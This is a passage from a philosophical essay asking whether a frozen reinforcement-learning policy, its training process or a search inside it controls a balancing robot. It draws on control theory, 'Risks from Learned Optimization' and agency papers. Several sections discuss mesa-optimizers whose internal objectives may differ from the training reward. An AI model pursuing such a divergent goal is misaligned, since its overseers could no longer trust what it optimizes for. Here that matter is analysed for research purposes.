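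A policy can control x without holding it constant. If wind adds 1 to the error at every step, the error settles at 2 under the stored rule, because there the correction of −1.4 offsets both the wind and the tipping. Weinberger makes the same point about the governor. The engine's speed still varies a little with the workload, contrary to many textbook accounts, and Weinberger thinks the governor's function is better described as matching the supply of steam to demand.

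That description also helps separate controllers from systems that settle down without one. In a bath with the tap running and the drain open, deeper water drains faster, so the depth returns to a level at which outflow equals inflow. Weinberger notes that negative feedback alone doesn't distinguish the governor from simple stabilizing processes like this. But the governor also varies a supply of energy to meet changing needs, and so does the robot's policy, which makes the motors push harder when correcting the lean takes more force.

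### Stored actions and stored feedback

An engineer could also record the corrections −5.6, −2.8 and −1.4 and have the machine play them back without reading x. With a growth factor of 1.2, the error after three steps depends on the size of the gust:

| Error after the gust | Stored rule | Recorded corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 4.5 |
| 0 (no gust) | 0 | −12.8 |

After a gust of 8, an observer could not tell the two machines apart. After a gust of 10, the recording leaves an error that soon starts growing again. With no gust, the recording makes the machine fall over in the opposite direction.

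Engineers call the recording open-loop control and the rule a feedback law. Both exist in full before run time. The phrase "executing built-in adjustments" is misleading because it describes both machines, even though only the recording has the adjustments themselves built in. The feedback law has only a built-in relation between error and adjustment, which is to push back by 0.7 for every unit of error. The recording also has no readiness in Frankfurt's sense, because it would have put out the same three numbers whatever happened.

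Real systems can fall between reacting to their sensors and playing back fixed commands. A policy that reads its sensors once a second and sends fifty motor commands based on each reading cannot react to changes until the next reading.

### The argument from absence

Whatever compensates for a gust of wind must act differently depending on whether the gust came and how hard it blew. A training run that finished last month can't do that because the gust can't affect it, so the training run isn't what compensates. Unlike Frankfurt's driver, a finished optimizer is also neither prepared to intervene nor in a position to do so.

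The argument that the policy has control is about making corrections, which is a different job from choosing the rule for making them. One reply is that people often control things in their absence. Somebody who sets the thermostat to 20 degrees and goes to work has, in a sense, controlled the temperature of the room all day. The training process controls the robot in the same sense, because its result determines whether the robot stays up. But if a window blows open at noon, the thermostat turns the heating on without the person at work knowing about it.

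This view is weaker when training continues after deployment. A company that logs every fall and retrains its robots each month is ready to intervene and may prevent the same fall from happening again, but it is far too slow to catch a robot that is already falling. The company and its optimizer therefore have some control over how the robots behave over months, while only the policy has control during any one gust.

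### The argument from habit and skill

People also act on responses they acquired earlier. Kasirzadeh and McGeer take up the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between habits, such as tying shoelaces or reciting the alphabet, and skills, such as mountaineering. Both come from practice, in which a person tries something, gets feedback and changes their behaviour, at least roughly as in reinforcement learning. People learn to tie their shoelaces through childhood practice, but they do the tying themselves, just as the experienced driver took lessons but steers the car herself.

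People can still relearn, but someone who lost all capacity to learn new habits tonight would presumably still be the one tying their laces tomorrow. They could not learn a new knot, but losing the ability to learn is different from losing control over what they already do.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer also discuss a physical duplicate of a skilled animal, made by clever tinkering, that would have the original's abilities without ever having practised. This suggests that an ability rests on present structure, however that structure arose. They think the example is misleading about living things, whose abilities fade without regular use. A dog that nobody tells to sit eventually stops sitting on command. Reinforcement-learning systems need far less upkeep, and their stored weights don't degrade from disuse. This makes a frozen policy a clearer example than a pianist of an ability that rests on present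 structure.

The comparison with people is weaker for skills than for habits. Ryle thought that a skilled performer modifies each performance in the light of the last: "The agent is still learning." A frozen policy without memory can't do this. A policy with memory can do it only within the limits of what the memory holds, and experiments are needed to find out how much that allows. Kasirzadeh and McGeer put simple reinforcement-learning tasks such as balancing a pole near habits, and place complex games such as Go closer to skills. A defender of the policy can therefore claim the control that people have over their habits, but needs more evidence to claim the control they have over their skills. Habits are enough for control in the thin sense, since a person tying a stiff new lace can pull harder without having to learn anything.

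### Interpreting a machine without its history

The idea that origins don't matter has a formal counterpart in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022), which gives conditions for consistently treating a machine as having beliefs and a goal. These conditions depend only on how the machine works now. Biehl and Virgo contrast this approach with the definition by Kenton and colleagues, which takes into account the process that created the system.

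A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of a decision problem with a hidden state. The state changes over time, partly in response to actions, and sensor readings give some evidence about it. Each combination of state and action has a reward. The ideal decision-maker assigns a probability to each possible state and updates this belief by Bayes' rule after every reading. It then picks the action with the highest long-run expected reward given that belief.

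Biehl and Virgo's machine is much plainer. It has an internal state m, a rule for changing m when an input arrives and a rule that turns m into an output. The machine counts as solving the POMDP if there is a map ψ from machine states to beliefs that satisfies two conditions:

```
1. whenever an input takes the machine from m to m′,
   Bayes' rule takes the belief ψ(m) to the belief ψ(m′)

2. output(m) = the optimal action for the belief ψ(m)
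```

In their example, m is a number between 0 and 1 that, under ψ, represents the probability that the hidden state has the first of two possible values. The machine outputs action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose m starts at 0.5 and the input "2" arrives twice. Fixed formulas change m to 0.12 and then to about 0.105, so the output switches from action 2 to action 1. Applying Bayes' rule to the hidden state gives the same numbers. The threshold comes from a solution to this problem that an engineer published in 1978.

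The machine never observes a reward, just as nothing on board the two-wheeled robot computes one. Its beliefs have to be consistent, but they needn't be true. The blind mouse that keeps going to the right even after somebody has moved the cheese could therefore count as acting optimally on a false belief, though it is not an agent under the causal test. Two machines with the same workings are also judged the same way, even if an optimizer produced one and somebody typed in the other.

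This defines a rational agent, not control. The definition is strict because it requires exact Bayesian updating and optimal actions, which a trained network is unlikely to achieve for the problem its engineers had in mind. But the interpreter may choose the problem, which makes the definition easier to satisfy. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) points out that a given system usually has many interpretations as an agent, and that adopting any of them is optional.

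### The lookup-table objection

A robot could run on a huge table that lists every possible sequence of sensor readings with an action next to each. The robot looks up its readings and takes the action listed. If the actions are the right ones, then on this view the table controls the robot. Many people find that hard to accept, because whoever filled in the table seems to have done all the work of choosing the actions.

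McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) sharpen this worry in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They prove that for any deterministic policy, there is some combination of a goal and an environment for which that policy is the only optimal one. The construction is almost trivial, since it attributes to the system the belief that if it ever departs from what it will in fact do, it will permanently lose all chance of success. The lookup table is therefore uniquely optimal for some goal and environment, and so is the recording of three corrections, even though it ignores its input.

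McGregor and colleagues accept that explaining a real system this way would rarely if ever be useful. They suspect that the solution is bounded rationality, the study of what is optimal for a system with limited memory or other constraints, but they have only begun to work on it.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, address the same difficulty with a definition closer to control. An observer first picks a good set, the states in which things are going well. The machine is a good regulator if the good set contains at least one group of states that the machine and its surroundings never leave once they are in it. Suppose that the good set in the earlier example is every error from −10 to 10, the growth factor is 1.2, and there are no further gusts. With the stored rule, the error stays in that range from any starting point within it. With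 no correction, the error stays in the range only if it starts at exactly zero, but that single state is strictly enough for a machine that does nothing to count as a good regulator.

They prove that every good regulator can be interpreted as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. This includes a doorstop, whose only "belief", which never changes, is that the door is somewhere it ought to be. They reply that some interpretations are trivial, and that a detective who follows clues and rules out suspects is "intertwined" with the surroundings in a way that a doorstop isn't, with many systems in between. This seems right, but they don't yet offer a way to measure how intertwined a system is.

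But a defender of the policy can use the older test instead of relying on interpretation. That test is whether the output varies with the disturbance in a way that reduces the error. The table passes and the recording fails, which seems correct. One could write u = −0.7x as a table with a row for each error, and it would make the same corrections to bring an error of 8 down to 1. It would be strange if the error were under control when a multiplication produced the −5.6 but not when a table did. Thin control doesn't require intelligence, which the table surely lacks.

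Actual policies can't be tables of this kind. Ten sensor values with ten levels each make ten billion combinations. At two bytes for each pair of torques, the table would take up 20 gigabytes, even without any memory of earlier readings. The two-wheeled robot's whole policy fits in 8 megabytes, so its weights have to use what different situations have in common. But this is a fact about real networks, and someone who thinks a table could never control anything will say the same of a compressed table.

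That position rules out too much. A frozen program that searches through thousands of plans before each move is also a fixed function from readings to actions, at least if it uses no randomness, so it could in principle be written out as a table. If the possibility of such a table is enough to show that a policy lacks control, then the searching program lacks control too. So anyone who thinks that search makes the difference has to argue that it matters how a policy arrives at its action, because the weights settle the action beforehand whether or not the policy searches.

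## The view that a policy controls only if it searches among options

A frozen policy might compute its next action from a stored formula, or it might consider possible actions, predict where each would lead, and take the best. The middle view is that only the policy that searches has control of its own, because only it selects among options by their expected results. A policy that doesn't search may respond very well, but it has only been optimized, since the selection that made its responses good happened during training.

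On this view, a chess program that looks ahead controls its play even after its weights are frozen. The two-wheeled robot's network doesn't control the wheels, unless it turns out to be searching internally.

### Optimizers and bottle caps

The view borrows from a definition of optimizers, not of control. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents.

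Their contrasting case is a bottle cap, which is good at keeping water in the bottle but runs no optimization algorithm. The optimizer was the person who searched through possible designs for one that would hold water. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose, which is what somebody or something optimized it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for. The bottle cap has a purpose but no goal, and they think the same is true of most image classifiers.

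Gradient descent is an optimizer under this definition because it searches through possible weights. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls it the base optimizer. The network it finds usually won't be an optimizer, but it could be, for example if it predicts the outcomes of several plans and picks the plan with the best outcome. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). The term refers to the whole network, not to an agent inside it. The objective that guides the network's search may differ from the training objective.

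The definition is about internal structure, not behaviour, so a table of a searching program's answers isn't an optimizer, although it behaves the same. Hubinger and colleagues accept this consequence and say that a model that learns a separate output for every input will never be a mesa-optimizer. A supporter of the search requirement can therefore grant that the weights determine the action in both cases and still distinguish the program from the table.

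Hubinger and colleagues don't address why that distinction should matter for control. They define optimization because they worry about trained systems that competently pursue the wrong objective. A conclusion about control requires the further premise that a system can't direct its behaviour towards a result without comparing ways of getting there. They give this premise little support. They point out that the trained model is what acts on its inputs, whether or not it searches, and that after training its actions no longer depend on the base optimizer's objective. They also say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent behaviour that worries them.

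### What searching at run time adds

The best support for the extra premise comes from unfamiliar situations. A base optimizer has to find responses that work across every situation the policy might meet, while a searching policy only has to find a good action for its current situation. It can do so immediately, even if nothing like that situation came up in training.

Hubinger and colleagues have a toy model of this trade-off. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit cuts the remaining candidates in half. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own way of behaving. Training supplies P bits in total. The policy's own search supplies x bits in whatever situation it faces, and it takes f(x) bits of training to produce a policy that can search that well:

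```
optimization per situation = (P − f(x)) / N  +  x
```

The training left over for tuning is spread across all N kinds of situation, while the search is concentrated on the one at hand. Suppose each bit of search uses up 50 bits of training. With 10 kinds of situation, adding a bit of search removes 5 bits of tuning from each, which is a net loss. With 1,000 kinds, it removes only 0.05 bits from each. The model relies on admittedly questionable simplifications, but it explains why simple rules are enough for tic-tac-toe while the best chess and Go programs of the time had a search procedure that programmers wrote by hand. Researchers can test whether gradient descent ever produces such a procedure on its own by checking whether a network forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them, as *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does.

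In *Optimisation*, Raymond Douglas (2026) similarly distinguishes behaviour guided by predictions from behaviour selected for its results. Douglas thinks predictive systems keep achieving their goals in new conditions, as far as their model of the world allows, while the products of selection generalise fairly poorly and may reliably reach outcomes without intending them. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the essential property of agency is the ability to model the outcomes of possible actions.

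This seems right about the value of prediction, but prediction and search are different things. Take the earlier machine whose error x grows by 20% a step and whose stored rule is u = −0.7x. Replace the rule with a search. For each candidate correction, the new machine predicts the next error and computes a cost, which is the square of that error plus 5/7 of the square of the correction (to discourage violent ones). When the error is 8, some of the candidates look like this:

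| Correction | Predicted next error | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 | 92.2 |
| −4 | 5.6 | 42.8 |
| −5.6 | 4 | 38.4 |
| −8 | 1.6 | 48.3 |

The searching machine picks −5.6, the same value the stored rule gives, and the two agree for every other error. The search requirement implies that only the searching machine controls the error.

They do come apart if errors start to grow by 80% a step and somebody enters the new figure in the searching machine's model. It then corrects by 1.05 for every unit of error, so the error shrinks by a quarter each step. Under the stored rule it grows by 10%. That is a real advantage. But if nobody updates the model, the search goes on choosing 0.7 per unit and fails in the same way as the stored rule. A little algebra also gives the cheapest correction without trying any candidates:

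```
best u = −a × x / (1 + 5/7)        a = growth factor in the model
```

A machine that evaluates this formula will respond to the new figure just as well as the searching machine, without comparing options. So the flexibility comes from a model that can be corrected and a rule that depends on that model. A supporter of the middle view could instead require only that the policy work out its action from predicted consequences, whether by search or by formula. I think that's the better requirement, but it covers systems that the 2019 definition excludes.

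### Selection and control

Guided missiles are among the excluded systems, and Abram Demski discusses them in *Selection vs Control*, his reply to the 2019 paper. Demski thinks the word "optimization" conflates two kinds of process. A selection process, such as gradient descent, produces a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is and then tries another. Only the final output matters. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, travels a single path. It can't start again and try another, and each turn it makes affects which turns are available later. To judge whether its path was good, we have to compare it with paths it could have taken but didn't.

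Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers selection and leaves out control. Demski agrees that nobody needs to worry about bottle caps, but many kinds of system fall between a bottle cap and a chess program. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. Plants are like very complex thermostats, and achieve complicated things with no apparent internal target. A guided missile can keep a simple model of where its target is and steer by explicit formulas, much like the machine with the algebra (Demski isn't sure how actual missiles work). The chess program is the only one of these that clearly searches. Demski thinks things become "agent-like" somewhere before that stage.

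One of the 2019 paper's authors replied with a reason for focusing on selection. Given a very different input, a selecting system will still pick something that scores well on its objective, while a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. The author had fairly low confidence in this, and the example above suggests why. A search with an outdated model still picks whatever scores best in the model, but that choice may not work in the world.

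Another reader thought that Demski had undervalued control. If a hot tub is too cold, you could compare any number of heater schedules, but none will beat leaving the heater on until the water is warm. The reader argued that people search when they don't yet know what to do, and build a controller once they do. Demski answered that search also works best with a good model, as in chess, where the rules are perfectly known and searching still helps. The hot tub does show that a system can lack search because its problem is already solved, rather than because it is missing an ability.

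Selection and control often occur together. Engineers build their most powerful controllers with a search inside, and they also use search to find controllers. Demski's example of the latter is a neural network that learns to control a robot from a physics simulation. That description fits the two-wheeled robot well. People who assign control to the training process point to the selection that produced the controller, and people who hold the middle view require another selection inside it, but steering is distinct from both kinds of selection.

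In *On Goal-Models*, Richard Ngo (2026) considers an arrangement in which selection is the outer loop and control the inner one. A rocket with a fixed target keeps checking whether it is on course and adjusts, without calculating how bad each way of missing would be. But something has to select the target first, just as a musician has to choose a piece before practising it. Ngo then suggests that the outermost loop may also be control, because people select goals that fit the picture of themselves they are trying to maintain. Under the first arrangement, the middle view has a fair point that the robot never chooses where to go, but the robot still runs the inner control loop.

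Demski tries several ways of making the distinction between selection and control precise and finds problems with each. Selection usually gets better feedback, for instance, but a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. He suspects that the two are kinds of analysis, not kinds of object. Analyzing a system as selection means looking inside it for candidates, scores and plans, while analyzing it as control means looking from outside at how well it does with its one chance. A game-playing program can be analyzed as a controller to find out how it will do against a human opponent, or as a selection process to find out how its search works.

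*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes a related distinction between behavioural and mechanistic definitions of goal-directedness, and emphasises the fit between a formal model and the system it describes. Whether a program compared forty moves before choosing one is still a fact about the program, not a matter of perspective. But if Demski's suspicion is correct, failing to find a search doesn't rule out control, because the outside analysis doesn't depend on finding one.

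### Withholding the word "agent"

Alex Turner's *Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”* (2023) argues for finding out whether a trained policy plans internally before calling it an “agent.” Turner compares using the word earlier to a detective calling one of the suspects “criminal” at the start of the investigation. He proposes saying “policy” until somebody has found out how the policy works. He considers “agentic” a fair description if the policy turns out to look three steps ahead in pursuit of a goal it represents internally. He adds that researchers were already calling policies agents by 1995, long before anyone could have studied what modern networks compute.

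This rule concerns evidence and naming, and it is compatible with all the views about control. Turner leans towards thinking that reinforcement learning does organize a network's abilities around pursuing goals. According to a reply to the post, the name "policy" can be confusing when applied to a whole game-playing program, because in some of these programs a "policy network" is only one part of a tree search.

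A later reviewer of Turner's post says that he has a point but takes it too far. The reviewer defines an agent as a system that learns models of its environment, uses them to make plans and carries out those plans. The reinforcement-learning algorithm, including training, fits this definition better than the policy alone, because the policy is the algorithm's plan and deployment is the execution. To qualify by itself, the policy would have to be able to do something like reinforcement learning within its own memory. This definition is stricter than the search requirement, because a frozen chess program that searches before every move still fails it if the program learns nothing about its environment.

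Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* assumes that agency comes in a range of forms, and argues that artificial reinforcement-learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. Those that use a model of the environment to search forward are capable of something more, which "may reasonably be called action for reasons". Search therefore marks an important difference between two forms of agency, rather than the boundary between agents and everything else. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* puts the lower boundary between reinforcement learning, which is a kind of process that gives rise to goals, and the supervised learning used for image classifiers and spam filters, which is not.

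*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) also treats agency as a matter of degree. It describes a chess network that instantly proposes a move as doing "a form of implicit planning", in contrast to a program that explicitly considers different paths. Control could come in degrees too. A system that can compare futures has more ways of reaching a result than one that can only react, and will often reach it in a wider range of circumstances.

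### Acting without comparing options

The search requirement may exclude people, who seem to search very little. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett argues that humans don't satisfy the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer, although Hubinger and colleagues use them as an example. He suggests that the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives when it makes a decision, after heuristics have already narrowed the choice. He also doubts that it compares even those few against an explicit objective.

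Commenters replied that people obviously do plan sometimes, as when they are trying to get out of debt. One commenter imagined three prisoners. Alice thinks about escaping every free moment. Carol never plans an escape, though she would walk out through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour working on his escape. For prison security, Bob is much more like Alice than like Carol, so a small amount of search can matter a great deal. This is a good argument about danger, but it doesn't support the view that control requires search, because Carol controls her legs as much as the others do when she walks to the prison library.

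Barnett's other example is a network that moves through a maze collecting keys. It seems to search for the best route to each key, but it could be following a simple heuristic: move along the wall until a key comes into view, then go towards it. The only selection happens at the last stage, where the network takes the action with the highest output. A coauthor of the 2019 paper was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, and cared more about the claim that their goals can differ from the reward.

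That last stage makes it hard to say what counts as search. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, trains a network to estimate how much reward each available action will eventually bring, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. Such a policy selects among options by their expected results. The blind mouse on the ice could work like this, with 0.70 stored for going right and 0.30 for going left. It would behave the same as a mouse that had only "go right" stored, and would keep choosing right after somebody moved the cheese. If comparing two stored numbers is enough for control, the search requirement excludes very little. If it isn't, a supporter of the requirement has to explain why the predictions must be recalculated each time. That explanation will probably appeal to coping with change, which depends on the model and not on the comparison.

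Model-free systems can also be very capable. A comment on *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* names OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and the game-playing program AlphaZero with its tree search removed. All of them seem fairly goal-directed, but they are counterexamples to this view only if they don't search internally, and they might do so in ways nobody designed.

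Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, consider the harder case of intent, which matters in practice because some harms, such as deception, are defined in terms of it. They concede that the ordinary idea of intent suggests planning and a causal model of the world. But they compare model-free policies to System 1, the fast, automatic kind of thought that psychologists sometimes distinguish from the slow, deliberate System 2. A driver who brakes when a child runs into the road means to stop, though she has no time to compare braking with swerving. If she can intend to stop without planning, then intent doesn't require planning, and a model-free policy's lack of planning doesn't rule out intent.

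The comparison has limits. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that psychologists accept the two-system division less widely than its popularity suggests, and the driver also has slower abilities that could have shaped her quick reaction. But control in the thin sense requires much less than intent, so the case for it doesn't depend on their whole argument. The driver controls the car while she brakes without searching among options.

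## The view that the answer depends on where the system is bounded

Each view so far locates control in only one place, either the training process, the running policy, or a search inside the policy. On a fourth view, the question of what has control is incomplete until someone specifies what counts as the system and over what period. "What controls the wheels?" is like "How fast is the passenger moving?", which has one answer relative to the train and another relative to the platform.

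Abel, Barreto and colleagues make the most general case for this view in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, which is close to control in the thin sense. They break it into four conditions, taken largely from *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), and argue that checking each condition first requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. Together, the four choices make up a reference frame.

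### The four conditions

The first condition is individuality, which means that something separates the system from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may belong with the person or with the world depending on what the person is doing. The two-wheeled robot raises the same problem because it runs code that clips unsafe torques before they reach the wheels. The policy sometimes outputs unsafe torques if that code is part of the environment, but never does if the code is part of the policy.

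Moving the boundary can also change which policy is best. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers programs that learn video games from a shrunken image of the screen. Either the environment or the program could be treated as doing the shrinking, and the best possible policy may differ between the two, since the full image contains more information. Similarly, suppose the blind mouse on the ice has eyes that don't work. With the boundary outside the eyes, the position of the cheese counts as an input, and the best policy is to head for the cheese, which succeeds 75% of the time. With the boundary inside the eyes, the best policy is always to go right, which succeeds 70% of the time. A mouse that always goes right is therefore optimal only under the second boundary, though it gets the cheese 70% of the time under both. Jiang notes that, in general,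 a fixed policy's expected return doesn't depend on the boundary.

The second condition is that the system is the source of its own action. A bird flapping its wings meets it, while a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball doesn't. Abel and colleagues rely here on the causal test for agents, whose result depends on which variables the investigator puts in the model. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) illustrates this, again with the mouse. The test finds an agent if the model has separate variables for the rules, such as the chance of slipping, but not if it lacks them, even though the two models are essentially the same.

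The third is normativity, or having goals. As with the lookup table, any behaviour fits some goal, so an observer needs a further principle to rule out trivial ones, such as a rock's goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. That principle could be a preference for simple goals or for goals that help to predict the system.

The dispute about frozen policies is mostly about the fourth condition, adaptivity. A frozen policy adapts if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself has to change.

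Abel, Precup and colleagues prove a general version of this in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They treat an agent as a function from its history to action probabilities, and see no real distinction between an agent and a policy. They then pick a set of policies, called a basis, and ask whether the agent behaves as if it were switching among them in response to experience. Every agent does so for infinitely many bases, even excluding those that contain the agent itself. An agent that never settles on one member of a basis is a continual learner relative to that basis.

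The stored rule u = −0.7x comes out differently under two bases:

```
basis A:  all rules of the form "always apply correction c"
          the stored rule moves from −5.6 to −2.8 to −1.4, and
          never settles as long as gusts keep coming

basis B:  all rules of the form "apply −k × x"
          the stored rule stays at k = 0.7
```

This one-number controller never stops learning relative to basis A, but it has stopped relative to basis B. Under basis A, even a thermostat would count as learning, which invites the objection that the definition is empty. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* responds that the basis is not arbitrary in practice. Engineers choose a network, its possible weight settings form the basis, and gradient descent moves among them. Under that basis, a frozen policy has stopped learning. This position is more moderate than that of *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*,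 which calls such choices arbitrary, and it seems better.

### One robot in three frames

Abel and colleagues don't apply their conditions to a deployed robot. The comparison below extends their argument to the two-wheeled robot.

| | Weights alone | Running policy with its memory | Policy with its training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is inside | a file of less than 8 MB | the network, its memory and the computer running them | all of that, plus the simulator, reward and optimizer |
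| Time scale | none, since nothing happens | fractions of a second to minutes | a training run, or months if engineers retrain |
| Source of action? | no | yes, it turns readings into torques | yes, and it also produces the rule for doing so |
| Goal | only one that an observer assigns | staying up and reaching the target, judging by behaviour | a high score on the reward formula |
| What adapts | nothing | the torques and the memory | the weights, while training runs |
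| Controls | nothing | the robot's lean and path | the rule that the robot follows |

The claim that a frozen policy "just executes fixed numbers" gets much of its appeal from the first frame. A file of weights on a disk controls nothing, but neither does a file of the optimizer's code. Comparing stored weights with a running optimizer is therefore unfair. When both are running, the weights are part of a system that responds to its surroundings.

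In the second frame, the verdict depends on what counts as adapting. The running policy qualifies if applying different torques for different leans is enough. Because its memory can change how it responds to the same reading, it can also meet a somewhat stricter standard that requires such a change. It doesn't qualify if its weights have to change.

The third frame, which treats the policy and optimizer as one system, meets the strictest standard only while training runs. Kenton and colleagues allow for this frame when they say that the answer for a thermostat depends on whether one counts its creation process. After deployment, the larger system consists of a working policy and an idle optimizer. Barandiaran and colleagues require that an agent act as a whole, rather than through one internal module working in isolation. When the robot catches itself in a corridor, only the policy is active,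 so by their standard the recovery is a poor example of action by the whole system.

These differences can be roughly quantified. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define plasticity as how much influence, in bits, a system's observations have on its actions. They note that the same kind of formula could measure the influence on the system's internal state or on its choice of policy. Suppose a gust is equally likely to leave an error of 0, 4, 8 or 12. Under the stored rule, the gust determines which of four corrections comes next, so the observation has 2 bits of influence on the action. If the machine also stores the reading in memory, the observation has 2 bits of influence on its internal state too, but none on the rule itself. In the machine that plays back recorded corrections, the observation has no influence even on the action.

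The paper also suggests, as a speculation, that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment, which is the influence of its actions on its later observations. A frozen policy that catches a falling robot has both, as does a working thermostat. The condition is therefore easy to meet, though the recording does not meet it.

### Learning without an end point

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, criticises three habits in the field: modelling environments more carefully than agents, treating learning as finding a solution, and assuming that reward can express every goal. It recommends dropping the first two and treating the third with more nuance.

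The second habit, treating learning as the search for a solution, bears directly on frozen policies. Researchers typically imagine a program that plays a huge number of games of Go or backgammon until it plays optimally and has nothing left to learn. The field's standard model, the Markov decision process, encourages this picture. In it, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and at least one fixed policy is always optimal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* proposes studying learning as continuing adaptation, in which the program keeps improving and may never reach a solution, but leaves open how to measure progress without one. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, go further and list the focus on optimal policies among four foundations of the field that work against continual learning.

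A small experiment in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* shows a case where a program does worse if it stops learning. The environment had ten versions, each with its own best policy, and switched between them at random about once every 1,000 steps. The program's observations didn't reveal which version was active. One copy of a Q-learning program kept a constant learning rate, while another gradually reduced its rate to zero. Over 250 runs, the copy that stopped learning earned less reward on average. The researchers call this unsurprising, since no fixed policy in the set they considered was best for all ten versions.

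If learning means finding a solution, it ends naturally when the policy is frozen, and the policy is its result. But learning can also mean continuing to adapt, in which case freezing interrupts it and the policy preserves the learner's state at that point. It would then be misleading to call the frozen policy a learner, at least if changes in its memory don't count as learning.

A policy may still control something after it stops learning. The Q-learning program whose learning rate has reached zero still picks its actions according to where it is, and it does badly only when those choices no longer suit the active version of its environment. In a game like Go, whose rules stay the same, stopping learning may hurt performance much less. *Three Dogmas* is a proposal about what researchers should study, and somebody could accept all of it and still hold that the frozen policy steers the robot.

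### Whether the dispute is only about words

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. They propose sorting systems into three classes by how they process information. Class I systems have no memory, Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems change their own rules as a result of their activity. Only Class III systems can be agents, though being in that class isn't enough. By these definitions, the two-wheeled robot's frozen policy looks like Class II.

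Yet their classes seem to depend on a frame too. Their Class III example is an electronic component whose response depends on its recent past, with two slow variables that adjust its sensitivity and offset. Fixed equations govern those variables, so if we count them as part of the memory, the component follows a fixed rule and belongs in Class II. The lists of examples have the same problem. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, another name for the same device, in Class II. They put recurrent neural networks in Class III, although the robot's frozen network is recurrent and its weights never change.

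The objection also runs together being relative and being subjective. The passenger's speed relative to the platform is a perfectly objective fact.

*Defining Agency* raises a different objection, which *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats. If a system counts as an individual only because an observer draws a line around it, then the observer needs another observer to count as an individual too, and so on forever. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that observers make things into agents, but a frame is only a specification and doesn't require an observer.

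The positive proposal in *Defining Agency* is harder to dismiss. A living cell produces its own membrane and maintains itself, so it sets its own boundary, and some outcomes are good or bad for it whatever anyone else thinks. If so, one frame is privileged for bacteria. Robots don't produce or maintain themselves, so agency could depend on the frame for them but not for living things. Winning (2019), in *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, looks for a middle position in which agents are real relative to a perspective, but not an external one.

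For the robot, part of the dispute is verbal. People who assign control to training and people who assign it to the policy can agree that the robot will recover from a bump, that it will fall if somebody reverses its motor wires, and that retraining would probably fix this. If one side means control of the rule and the other means control of the robot's lean, they don't disagree.

But choosing a frame can't make every claim true. Wherever we draw the boundary, a training run that has ended can't respond to a bump, so saying that the optimizer keeps the robot from falling is a mistake, not a different choice of frame. Physics has rules for converting between reference frames, and quantities that are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a formal definition of a frame. Until someone supplies one, saying "it depends on the frame" can end an argument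 too early.

Some frames are also better than others for a given purpose. Abel and colleagues leave the choice of frame open but suggest that predictive or explanatory power might guide it. Demski suspects that selection and control are kinds of analysis, which also suggests that the choice depends on the purpose.

Someone who knows the robot's weights, memory and current readings can predict its next torque, and the training history adds nothing to that prediction. Predicting how next year's robots will behave requires knowing about the training process. Similarly, the bump and the policy explain why the wheels drove backwards at noon, while training explains why the policy responds to a bump that way.

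Assigning responsibility usually requires a wider frame than either. If the robot runs into a visitor, the people who chose the reward, tested the policy and decided to deploy it are the ones who could have foreseen the accident and can prevent another. Investigators would still need the narrow frame to find out whether the scanner missed the visitor or the network responded badly to an accurate reading. A company might choose frames to suit the answer it wants, crediting its engineers when the robot does well and blaming "the robot's decision" when it does harm. Settling on the question before drawing the boundary makes this harder.

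### Two controllers at different speeds

If the training process and the policy control different things, both can be in control. Suppose the company that retrains its robots every month does so by adjusting a single number, k, in the stored rule:

```
every step:   u = −k × x                  corrects the error
every month:  raise k if errors keep      corrects the rule
              growing despite u
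```

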